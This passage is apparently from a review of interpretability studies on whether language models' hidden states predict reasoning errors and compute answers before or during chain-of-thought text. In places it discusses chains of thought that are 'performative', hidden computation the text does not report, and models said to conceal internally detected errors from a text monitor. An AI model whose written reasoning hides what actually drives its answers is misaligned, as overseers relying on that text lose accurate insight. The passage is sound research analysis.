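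Comparing 93.4% with 32% is somewhat unfair, because the higher figure covers both necessary and unnecessary quantities, while the lower one covers only unnecessary ones. The paper does not give this probe's accuracy on unnecessary quantities alone, but we can estimate a rough limit. If a fifth of all quantities are unnecessary and all the probe's errors fall on them, it misreads 33% of them, about half the 68% error rate among the unnecessary quantities the model wrote. If more than a fifth are unnecessary, the gap is wider.

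### First wrong steps

For wrong solutions, the relevant probes are `can_next`, which predicts whether a quantity is ready to compute, and `nece_next`, which predicts whether it is both ready and necessary. In 228 solutions to problems with 20 operations, the first mistake was computing a quantity for which `nece_next` was false. `can_next` was also false in 227 of these cases, so nearly all these mistakes came from computing something too early. The `can_next` probe correctly predicted false in 172 of the 227 cases, and the `nece_next` probe did so in 119 of the 228.

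The table shows these results alongside some from harder problems. The last column counts cases where the hidden states were wrong in the same way as the text.

| Operations | Probe | Accuracy on all quantities | Correct on the model's mistakes | Wrong in the same way as the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, changed question | `nece` | 93.4% | 105 of 332 | 227 (68%) |
| 21, changed question (iGSM-hard) | `nece` | 89.6% | 262 of 1,280 | 1,018 (80%) |
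| 20 | `can_next` | 99.3% | 172 of 227 | 55 (24%) |
| 20 | `nece_next` | 99.2% | 119 of 228 | 109 (48%) |
| 23 | `can_next` | 99.0% | 473 of 667 | 194 (29%) |
| 23 | `nece_next` | 98.7% | 284 of 669 | 385 (58%) |
| 32 (iGSM-hard) | `nece_next` | 98.3% | 317 of 671 | 354 (53%) |

For `nece_next`, Ye and colleagues do report accuracy on cases where the right answer is "no", which allows a fairer comparison. That accuracy is 99.2% at 20 operations, so the probe gives a false "yes" for 0.8% of ordinary quantities. It does so for 48% of the quantities where the model first goes wrong, a sixtyfold increase that is too large to be due to chance.

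Still, these figures don't fully support the paper's claim that the model's errors "mainly stem from" states that wrongly mark a quantity as ready or as ready and necessary. At 20 operations, each probe makes the matching error in fewer than half of the cases. Counting a mistake as explained if either probe is wrong would give a figure between 48% and 72%, depending on how far the two sets of errors overlap, which the paper doesn't report. At 23 operations, `nece_next` alone makes the matching error in more than half of the cases. "About half" would be a safer summary than "mainly", and "stem from" makes a causal claim that the test cannot support. Ye and colleagues similarly attribute needless steps to errors in planning, although the probe correctly classified almost a third of the needless quantities as unnecessary.

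The cases also leave out some failures. At the 91.8% accuracy reported for 20 operations, about 336 of 4,096 solutions would be wrong. So roughly a third of those wrong solutions probably began with another kind of error, such as using the wrong inputs.

### Why a match is not yet a prediction

The test starts from written mistakes and checks for earlier hidden errors. To measure prediction, it would have to start from hidden errors and count how often the model goes on to make the mistake.

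Ye and colleagues don't report how often a hidden error is followed by a mistake in the solution, but their figures suggest that this is uncommon for needless steps. If each of the 4,096 problems has 15 quantities, there are about 61,000 in all, and at 93.4% accuracy the necessity probe misclassifies about 4,000 of them. Even if only half of those are unnecessary quantities classified as necessary, the 227 that appeared in correct solutions are about one in nine. Using the probe to warn of needless steps would therefore produce mostly false alarms, despite its high accuracy, because needless steps are rare and there are so many quantities.

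A match could also arise without the hidden error causing the written one. In a complicated problem, the hidden state may be ambiguous about whether a quantity is ready, and that ambiguity could cause errors in both the probe and the model's own later computation. A quantity that is both ready and necessary must be ready, yet the table shows 109 false "yes" readings for `nece_next` at 20 operations and only 55 for `can_next`. The probes therefore contradicted each other about the same quantity at the same point in more than 50 cases. This suggests ambiguity and is hard to reconcile with a single clear false belief that the model acts on.

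To settle whether the hidden error causes the written mistake, an experimenter would have to change that error and nothing else. In a problem where the model needlessly computes the number of walruses, she could find the part of the model's internal state that marks this number as necessary and steer it towards "unnecessary" before the model starts writing. If the state guides the writing, the solution should then omit that calculation and keep its other steps. In a problem that the model solves without the unneeded calculation, steering the state towards "necessary" should add it. Random changes of the same size, or a change that concerns another quantity, should have neither effect.

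In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) tried a similar intervention on Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced its feed-forward networks with transcoders, which imitate a network's output using few active features, many with a recognisable meaning. When asked to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. The researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

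They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that a hidden feature can cause a wrong step, but not how often this happens. The multiplication feature was in the last layer, just before the model chooses its next token, so switching it off may have made the model less likely to write a multiplication, without changing any earlier plan.

### States that register a mistake once it is written

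A month after the original paper, Ye and colleagues published a follow-up with a different interpretation of the same probe results. When a model names a quantity that isn't ready to be computed, the `can_next` probe correctly gives "no" about 60% of the time. The original paper emphasised the cases in which the probe wrongly gives "yes", while the follow-up emphasises those in which the mistake is detectable in the model's hidden states, a pattern it calls "regret".

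Ye and colleagues suggest that the model's states register the mistake too late to prevent it. Before naming a quantity, the model has to process many candidates at once and may wrongly treat one as ready to compute. After it writes the name, attention can concentrate on that quantity's inputs, one of which is missing, but the model can't delete the name.

This explanation also implies that the earlier test's counts in the table could understate how often hidden errors occur. The probe reads the state after the model has processed the quantity's name, which may differ from the state in which the model chose that name. The probe's "no" can therefore be correct even if there was a hidden error when the model chose the name.

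Ye and colleagues also used the probe to repair solutions. After each sentence, the probe checked whether the quantity had been ready. If not, the software deleted the sentence and had the model write another, this time choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, with at most ten retries per solution. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy rose from about 78% to 80%. This was slightly better than beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones. The gain was small for a detector described as 99% accurate. Accuracy rose much further with a perfect detector.

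The paper attributes this to the probe being 99% accurate rather than 100%. But the 99% is an average over all quantities, nearly all of which the model handles correctly. On the model's first mistakes at this length, the probe was right only 71% of the time. Retrying also selects for errors the probe misses, because the software keeps generating sentences until one passes. In the same paper, training on corrected mistakes worked far better than retrying.

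Hidden states can also contain the right value when the model writes a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to choose between competing variables and gave the wrong value. A linear probe on the last layer still identified the correct value in 74% of these trials, compared with about 2% for guessing. Some mistakes therefore happen because the model fails to use information in its hidden states.

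### Predicting success before the first word

Large pretrained models solve problems in ordinary language, without a fixed format that a parser can check. Most studies of them therefore test something simpler, whether the hidden states predict a correct final answer.

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's success on a problem can be predicted before it writes anything. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three sets of maths problems: multiple-choice algebra questions (AQuA), Chinese school exercises (Cn-k12) and olympiad problems. For each model and set, they collected 10,000 solutions for training and 1,000 for testing, half of them correct. They then trained a small neural network to predict success from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

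They compared it with BERT, an older and much smaller language model that was given only the text of the prompt. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Problems | Llama: BERT | Llama: hidden states | Mistral: BERT | Mistral: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |

Predictions from the hidden states were more accurate than BERT's every time, but by only 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Afzal and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the states contain information about intermediate calculations. That conclusion is too strong, because an 8-billion-parameter model may just be better than BERT at recognising a hard question. For Llama's olympiad solutions, the probe's accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last, which fits this simpler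 explanation. A probe that tracked the calculation should have improved as the calculation went right or wrong. On AQuA, accuracy did improve, from 60.0% to 69.4%, so question difficulty may not fully explain the probe's accuracy.

The probe's 76.4% accuracy was measured on an even split of correct and incorrect solutions, but Llama normally solved only 22% of the olympiad problems. At that rate, always predicting failure would be right 78% of the time. If the probe remained 76.4% accurate on both successes and failures, fewer than half of the solutions it marked as successful would be correct.

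### Is the probe reading the solution or the question?

A probe can predict mistakes without detecting anything about a particular attempt, for example by learning that the model usually fails on geometry questions or long questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies factual questions, recommends also training a simple classifier on features of the prompt such as its length, subject and keywords. Only the probe's advantage over this classifier counts as evidence of information inside the model. The paper says studies of this kind usually omit this comparison.

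Another approach is to compare several attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty constant. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports both this comparison and the more common one across problems. It uses MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and measures results by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

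A linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, reached 0.95 on complete solutions and 0.79 on the first step alone. A classifier that counted the words in that first step reached 0.59. When asked to rate its confidence, the model gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5 and its correct ones 4.87. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally but conceal them.

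Comparing attempts at the same problem gives much less support to that conclusion. In four ordinary models, wrong attempts scored higher than correct ones, but the difference was very small in one of them, and each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems. In a reasoning model, correct attempts scored slightly higher.

Using the probe to choose between solutions is a more informative test. A probe that recognises errors in a solution should do well, but recognising hard problems wouldn't help it choose between solutions to the same problem. For each problem, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote 12 solutions and the probe picked the one with the lowest error score. The chosen solution was correct 62% of the time, against 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was correct for 88% of problems, which is the highest score any selection method could have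 reached. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than random choice.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to correct the reasoning. Removing the probe's error direction from the hidden states improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and mixing in states from a correct solution often made the output incoherent. They infer that the signal indicates errors but does not cause them. The small gain from removing the direction is some evidence for this, but a direction that marked difficulty would give the same result, since removing a sign of difficulty doesn't make a problem easier. The incoherent outputs are little evidence either way, because mixing states from two solutions can break the output whether or not the model uses the error signal.

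Even when the answers compared are to the same question, a probe may detect something other than correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on 237 pairs of such answers, one correct and one incorrect. In 78% of the pairs, the model committed to the incorrect answer earlier than to the correct one. The probe picked out the correct answer in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the rest, which is close to guessing. It seems to have learned mostly to detect how early an answer appears.

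### Finding the wrong step

Researchers who want to repair a solution also need to know where it failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in long solutions by two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut each wrong solution off at various points and had the model continue several times from each one. They considered the solution recoverable if some continuations reached the right answer, and placed the failure at the step after which almost none did.

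Their probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided before the test that only a lead of at least 0.05 would count as evidence that the probe used hidden information, and its lead was smaller than that in both models.

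It was much worse at finding the step that ruined the solution. This step typically comes about 70–75% of the way through, so a rule that always guesses a late step does fairly well. No single probe beat that rule. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat it in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes did slightly better than the rule in one of two versions, which suggests that the states contain a little more information than length alone.

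The choice of training data also affected which failures the probes missed more often. For the larger model, the ordinary probe missed 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step, but only 47% of those that remained recoverable to the end. Another probe read the same hidden states but was trained on the success rates of the continuations and had other changes in design. It missed a larger share of the recoverable solutions than of those ruined by a single step. Subhnil and colleagues caution that their labels come from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point and may be too noisy for a probe to do well.

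### From one dataset to another

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an internal sign of faulty reasoning works on more than one kind of problem. Their classifier judged each step from the network of influences between active features, including how many were active and how strongly they affected the output. On arithmetic expressions its AUROC was 0.92, against 0.76 for the best alternative, a score based on the model's output probabilities. On GSM8K it was 0.70, against 0.63, and simple probes on the hidden states reached only 0.56.

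Most of the advantage disappeared when the task changed. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, below the score based on output probabilities, and the one trained on true-or-false logic expressions scored 0.44, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored performance, so the method can learn several kinds of error, but it did not find a signal common to them all. Even the classifier trained on GSM8K would have to flag 80% of correct steps to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

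Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, use a formula that requires no trained classifier, so they can apply it unchanged across datasets. They measure how far the hidden state at each layer moves from one token to the next, give more weight to the layers that change the state most at that token, and average the result over the solution.

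In five reasoning models, correct solutions generally showed more movement than incorrect ones. The difference was largest on GSM8K and MATH-500, clear on science questions, and weak on subjects such as law and history that depend more on recall. The pattern therefore transfers across maths datasets better than Zhao and colleagues' classifier did, but it was weaker and less consistent in two models without reasoning training, one of which specialised in maths.

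Solution length was also a strong predictor of mistakes, because reasoning models tend to write more when they fail. Furuya and Tanimura therefore grouped Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 solutions by length, and the measure still separated correct from incorrect solutions within each group, so length probably does not explain the whole effect. Problem difficulty could still explain it, because the correct and incorrect solutions in a group can come from different problems.

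## Is the answer worked out before the writing or during it?

A model could have the whole plan for the bakery problem before it starts writing without having worked out any of the numbers. Probes for necessary steps and probes that predict whether a solution will succeed do not show when the model works out 56, 36 and 9. To find out, researchers have to look for each number in the hidden states at every point in the text and note where it first appears.

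Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this on short arithmetic problems. They found that models work out each number at about the time they write it, and they call the chain of thought faithful. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the final answer inside much larger models. They often found it long before the text gave any sign of it, and they call much of the chain of thought performative. The findings conflict less than those labels suggest, because the early answers came mostly from questions that test recall, and the late ones from sums that build on each other.

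### Dating a number with probes

A typical problem from Kudo and colleagues is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" Every value is a single digit. The problems have five levels, which differ in how many calculations the answer takes, whether an equation uses a letter before its value is available, and whether the problem includes an equation that the answer doesn't need. Problems at the same level have the same form but vary in their letters, digits and plus or minus signs.

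The prompt gives three worked examples, and the model writes its chain in the same style. For the problem above, it copies out both equations before solving either. It then writes B = 5, repeats the equation for A, replaces B with 5 to get A = 1 + 5, and finishes with A = 6.

The form never changes within a level, so a given token position always marks the same place in the solution. The researchers could therefore train a separate linear probe for each combination of position, layer and letter to predict that letter's digit. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe couldn't score well by detecting 2 and 3 in the hidden state and giving a memorised answer of 5.

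They then dated each value to the first position at which the probe on the best layer was more than 90% accurate:

t*(v) = min { t : maxₗ acc(t, l, v) > 0.9 }

Here v is the letter, l is the layer, and t is the token position, counted from the start of the chain. A negative t* means the value was readable before the model began to write. Thresholds of 85% and 95% gave similar results.

The table shows how well the best probe did before the chain began, in Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba.

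| Level | Example | Best accuracy before the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | A 35.8%, B 100% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | A 49.2%, B 21.6% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | A 17.9%, B 50.5% |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ? | A 17.2%, B 47.7%, C 43.7% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | A 18.1%, B 22.6%, C 50.6% |

Only the B in Level 1, which the problem states, passed the threshold early. Every value that the model had to calculate to reach the answer passed it later, in the equation where the model writes the result. At Level 5, for example, C became readable at "C = 3", B at "B = 5" and A at "A = 6".

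That late success is expected, because a model that is about to write 5 correctly must have the 5 in its hidden state in some form. The low accuracy before then is more informative. At Level 3, once the model has written B = 5, it needs only one more addition to get A. But the probe for A doesn't pass 90% until the model has copied out "A = 1 + B" and "A = 1 + 5", so the model doesn't seem to compute answers before writing out the steps, even when it easily could.

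The early accuracy also falls as the number of calculations rises. It is 100% for a value that needs no calculations, 36% to 51% for a value that needs one, and 17% to 23% for a value that needs two or three. The last range is probably no better than guessing. At Level 3, five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% for A, as we would expect if their probes had just learned to name the most common digit.

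### Nine models, one of them trained on maths

The researchers repeated the Level 3 test on other models. This table also gives the best accuracy before the chain began.

| Model | A (two calculations) | B (one calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 18.6% | 56.1% |
| Yi1.5 9B | 17.8% | 36.9% |
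| Yi1.5 34B | 22.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.8% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 17.8% | 28.9% |

No model had a readable final answer before it started writing. During the chain of thought, accuracy reached 100% for both letters in every model except Llama 3.2 3B, where it reached 93.2% and 95.4%.

Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba trained for mathematics, fits the pattern. B was slightly more readable early on than in the general model of the same size, and both values passed the threshold one token sooner. Maths training may have led the model to do slightly more of the work while reading the question, but it did not lead the model to work out the final answer at that stage.

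The scores for B are harder to interpret than those for A. An accuracy of 67% could mean that the model works out 2 + 3 exactly in some problems and not at all in others, or that it roughly estimates the result every time. Either way, it has done part of the calculation before writing, but the 90% threshold counts B as not yet worked out.

### Does the final answer depend on the chain?

Since a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent, Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They divided the hidden states into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, and replaced one block at a time with the corresponding block from a run on a different problem. They kept the written text fixed up to the token of interest and let the model produce only that token. They counted a patch as successful if the model wrote the value from the other problem.

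In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the states over the question had little effect on the final answer, while patching those over the later part of the chain had a strong effect. The intermediate values also depended mainly on the chain. The 5 in "B = 5" depended on the states over "B = 2 + 3" in the chain, and hardly at all on those over the same equation in the question. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the states over "B = 5" and not on those over "B = 2 + 3", so the model apparently looked up the result it had written instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

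The states over the question had a weak effect on "B = 5" in Qwen2.5-Math and the other model families, and an even weaker one in the general Qwen models. This fits with Qwen2.5-Math's slightly higher early probe score, but a small difference in one model is weak evidence about maths training in general.

The test rules out one version of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model stores its answer while reading and repeats it at the end. If Qwen2.5-7B did that, patching the question would have changed the answer. But the format may exaggerate the dependence on recent text. The chain copies out every equation, so the model never has to look back at the question. It might have to if it solved the problem in ordinary prose. The states over "B = 5" also encode the written 5, so replacing them is much like editing the text. The result therefore doesn't separate what the model reads from what it computes.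 Kudo and colleagues leave open whether hidden states over the question determine what the chain will contain.

### How the claim changed

In the study's first version, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (December 2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues instead concluded that models solve simple sub-problems before the chain begins and do more complicated calculations during it. They described this as a mixture of "think-to-talk", in which a model explains what it has already worked out, and "talk-to-think", in which it works things out by explaining.

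The main evidence that the answer is worked out before the writing was that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B could read B in Level 3 with 99.7% accuracy before the chain of thought began. In the 2026 version, the accuracy is 50.5%. Most of the drop is probably due to a stricter test of the probe, since a probe that has already seen 2 + 3 in training can supply the 5 itself, even if the model hasn't computed it.

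The 2024 version also reported a patching result that seemed to show early calculation. The researchers ran a second problem in which B's equation ended in a different digit, then copied the upper-layer states at that digit and the punctuation mark after it into the original run. When the model wrote its own chain, its final answer changed to match the second problem in all 2,000 tests. When the researchers forced it to follow the original chain, the answer never changed. Kudo and colleagues inferred that the model had solved B early and that the chain could override the stored result.

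A simpler explanation is that the copied states contained the new digit as well as anything the model had computed from it, so the patch in effect changed the problem. A model that reads the last digit as 4 will write "B = 2 + 4" and get a different answer, whether or not it had already done the addition. The revised claim, that models calculate the values they need during the chain, is therefore better supported than the original, though the partial scores for one-step sums are some evidence for the original.

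### The same problems without written steps

Qwen2.5-7B doesn't always need the steps it writes. Kudo and colleagues also tested it on problems of the same form with two shorter formats. In one, it wrote only the results (B = 5, A = 6), and in the other, it gave the answer immediately (A = 6).

| What the model writes | Correct answers | A readable before writing | B readable before writing |
|---|---|---|---|
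| Full chain | 100% | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| Results only | 99.5% | 34.8% | 69.7% |
| Answer only | 77.8% | 40.8% | 69.1% |

Leaving out the steps lowered the model's accuracy by about 22 percentage points, so writing them clearly helps. But the model still solved more than three-quarters of the problems without written steps, so it can usually do both calculations in its hidden states. When it works out B during a full chain, it may do so because the format gives it time rather than because it has to.

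In the answer-only format, no probe reached the 90% accuracy threshold for any value. Kudo and colleagues interpret this to mean that values are missing from the hidden states when the model can't solve the problem. But the threshold may explain the result. The model answered 77.8% of problems correctly, so a probe is unlikely to reach 90% accuracy on the right answers, even if it reads the model's own answers perfectly. The best probe for A reached 80.7%, close to the model's own score.

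The early columns of the table suggest that the less the model was going to write, the more it had worked out by the end of the question, though the researchers don't stress this. So even for the same problem, the timing seems to depend partly on how soon the model will have to produce the number, which it can infer from the format of the examples in its prompt.

### Answers that are readable almost from the start

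Boppana and colleagues studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), using two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of an exam-style test in 57 subjects, mainly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps to answer.

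At each point in a chain, they compared three ways of predicting the letter the model would finally choose:

- An attention probe read the hidden states so far. It learned which tokens to weight most heavily, combined their states and picked a letter.
- A forced answer came from cutting the chain off and making the model choose a letter at once.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and said which letter the model was heading for, or "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

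On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the chain, and the monitor matched them only later. The probe did better than chance on R1 even while the model was still reading the question. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe gave its chosen answer at least 90% probability at the first step and never fell below that. In one of these chains, the question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's probabilities barely changed.

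On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. For R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where a value near zero means that new text helped both about equally. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its chains did not closely track its hidden states even on the harder questions. The measure also does not capture any constant gap in accuracy, and the probe remained somewhat more accurate than the monitor on GPQA-Diamond too.

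Smaller models showed less of this. Averaged over all positions in the chain, the best probe on MMLU-Redux was 55% accurate for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion one and 88% for R1. A larger model stores more of the answers in its weights and needs less text to produce them.

The early answers were also nearly as accurate as the final ones. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence and taking the probe's letter as the answer kept 97% of the model's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% confidence threshold kept 97% of the accuracy and used half the tokens.

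Two features of the design probably affect the size of the gap. The monitor was told to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, while the probe always had to pick a letter, so the comparison favours the probe at the start. The probe was also trained only on MMLU-Redux, so the change of dataset could explain some of its slow start on GPQA-Diamond. This second point is less worrying because the forced answers, which needed no training, showed the same contrast.

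### Is it the difficulty or the multiple choice?

Kudo and colleagues asked for a number and Boppana and colleagues asked for a letter, so the difference in their results could come from the answer format as well as the difficulty of the questions. A model given a list of options can rule some out, and can recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. The list also makes the answer easier to predict with a probe, since a slight lean towards one of four letters is enough for a correct prediction.

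Format can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA-Diamond is also multiple choice. Xu and colleagues, whose probes found little planning of future words, ran a stronger test. They used the same probe and models to look for the final answer on 12 tasks, all of which had a fixed set of answers. The probe's accuracy rose early in the chain on multiple-choice tests of common sense and general knowledge, but not on Parity, a task where the model must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times.

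In the model that Xu and colleagues had trained on these tasks, the probe gave the right parity answer a probability of 51% after the model had counted the second-to-last digit and 97% after the last. The jump came this late even though parity has only two possible answers, which should make a guess easier than on MMLU. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model had all the information it needed from the start, but it hadn't done the counting.

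This supports the difficulty explanation if "difficulty" means the number of calculations that depend on each other. A person would find the Level 3 sums far easier than most of MMLU, but for a transformer, a fact that it can recall in one pass is easier than those sums.

Listing answer options may still affect when a model works out the answer to ordinary maths problems. The clearest test would be to give a model the same GSM8K problems with and without the options and compare when the answer appears. Xu and colleagues included GSM8K but converted it to multiple choice because their probe required it.

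Model size is another difference between the two main studies. Kudo and colleagues tested no model above 34 billion parameters, and a model as large as R1 might well solve a Level 3 problem while reading it. The same problem could then produce step-by-step calculation in a small model and performative text in a large one, though neither study tested this.

### A guess or a computed result

An answer that a probe can read early may also not yet be a decision. On nearly all the tasks Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, the answer that the probe read at the start was right less often than the model's answer without a chain, and much less often than its answer after a full chain. They describe the early signal as a vague gist of the answer. A chain can overturn such a signal. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that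 was right only for Python 2. R1 then identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading changed.

A probe that seems to detect a model's final answer may only be detecting the next word it will write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model names an option, its hidden state must contain that option, whether or not the model will choose it. They trained two probes on the same states, one to predict the option the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer. On a synthetic logic task, just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

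In that task the final answer appeared late, much as in Kudo and colleagues' sums. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model first wrote its answer in the conclusion, and 85.7% accurate one token before.

On MMLU questions the pattern reversed. In Qwen3-8B, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option to be named. Before the model had named any option, the probe already beat the best constant guess by 40 percentage points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it was reading the answer the model would give and not just recognising the correct option. These results are good support for Boppana and colleagues' central finding, and they come from researchers who set out to question how people interpret it. Han and colleagues still caution that a readable answer doesn't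 show when the model commits to it. On questions where they could compare the two stages, the probe's accuracy rose from 73.1% before the model first named its final answer to 90.0% afterwards, so the model may not have settled on some answers before naming them.

Another way to tell a guess from a computed result is to test whether a hidden state is enough to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied single states from a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer directly. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B recovered the answer. Most points in a chain therefore don't hold a finished result that the model can use without the rest of the chain, though some states may have failed because a state can lose its effect when it moves to a different context.

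The type of probe also matters. On R1, a linear probe that read one token at a time was only 31.9% accurate, compared with 88.0% for the attention probe on the same chains. Kudo and colleagues used linear probes, so they may have missed early answers. That risk is smaller in their case because they could train a separate probe for each position, which isn't possible with R1's long and varied chains. An attention probe might find more in their sums, but its results would be harder to interpret, since it could combine the 2 and the 3 from different tokens and do some of the addition itself.

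### Steps before values

Ye and colleagues' iGSM models had largely identified which quantities they needed by the end of the question. Kudo and colleagues' results suggest that models usually work out the values of such quantities later. Together, the findings fit the case in which the model plans the solution in its hidden states and relies on the written steps for the arithmetic.

But no one has shown both halves in the same model, and the arithmetic problems are a poor test of the first half. Every problem at a level has the same form as the three examples in the prompt, so the model can copy the order of the steps without working out which steps it needs.

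Level 4 offers a partial check, because the answer never depends on C. Kudo and colleagues note that probes could never read C reliably, and suggest that the models avoid calculating what they don't need. That holds once the chain begins, since the model writes out B and never mentions C again. But any work the models did on these sums before the chain, while reading the problem, was about equal for both. In Qwen2.5-32B, the best probe at that stage read the necessary B with 62.8% accuracy and the unnecessary C with 64.4%.

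## Does hidden computation shape the written steps, and do they report it?

Researchers test whether an early plan or answer affects the text by changing the hidden states and seeing whether the text changes, or by tracing a word the model wrote back to the internal features that led to it.

Both methods have produced clear cases in which hidden computation shapes what the model writes, and in several of them the text gives no sign of what shaped it. It is harder to say how often that happens, because measured rates depend heavily on the kind of influence and on who judges the text.

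### Tracing a word back through the model

The most detailed cases come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that led the model to produce one token.

To draw an attribution graph, the researchers first train a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. They then calculate how strongly each active feature affects other features and the output, remove the weak links, and group similar features by hand. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model writes only "Austin", but the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

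The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the real model. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Attribution graphs leave a lot out, including why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their cases show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

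### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the first case, Haiku completes the couplet whose opening line ends in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, the rhyme traces back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". Those features later helped produce "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find that the model improvised the rhyme.

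They then suppressed both candidates and strengthened a feature for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and when the researchers suppressed those features, the model's wording led to "habit" instead.

In 25 other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. A line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This is stronger evidence of planning than a probe could give, because changing the plan also changed the rest of the line to fit it.

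Even so, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and later studies suggest that other models often don't plan this way. *Where's the Plan?* compared probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the line-break probes were more accurate by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and by 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the line-break probes had a clear advantage only in the largest models.

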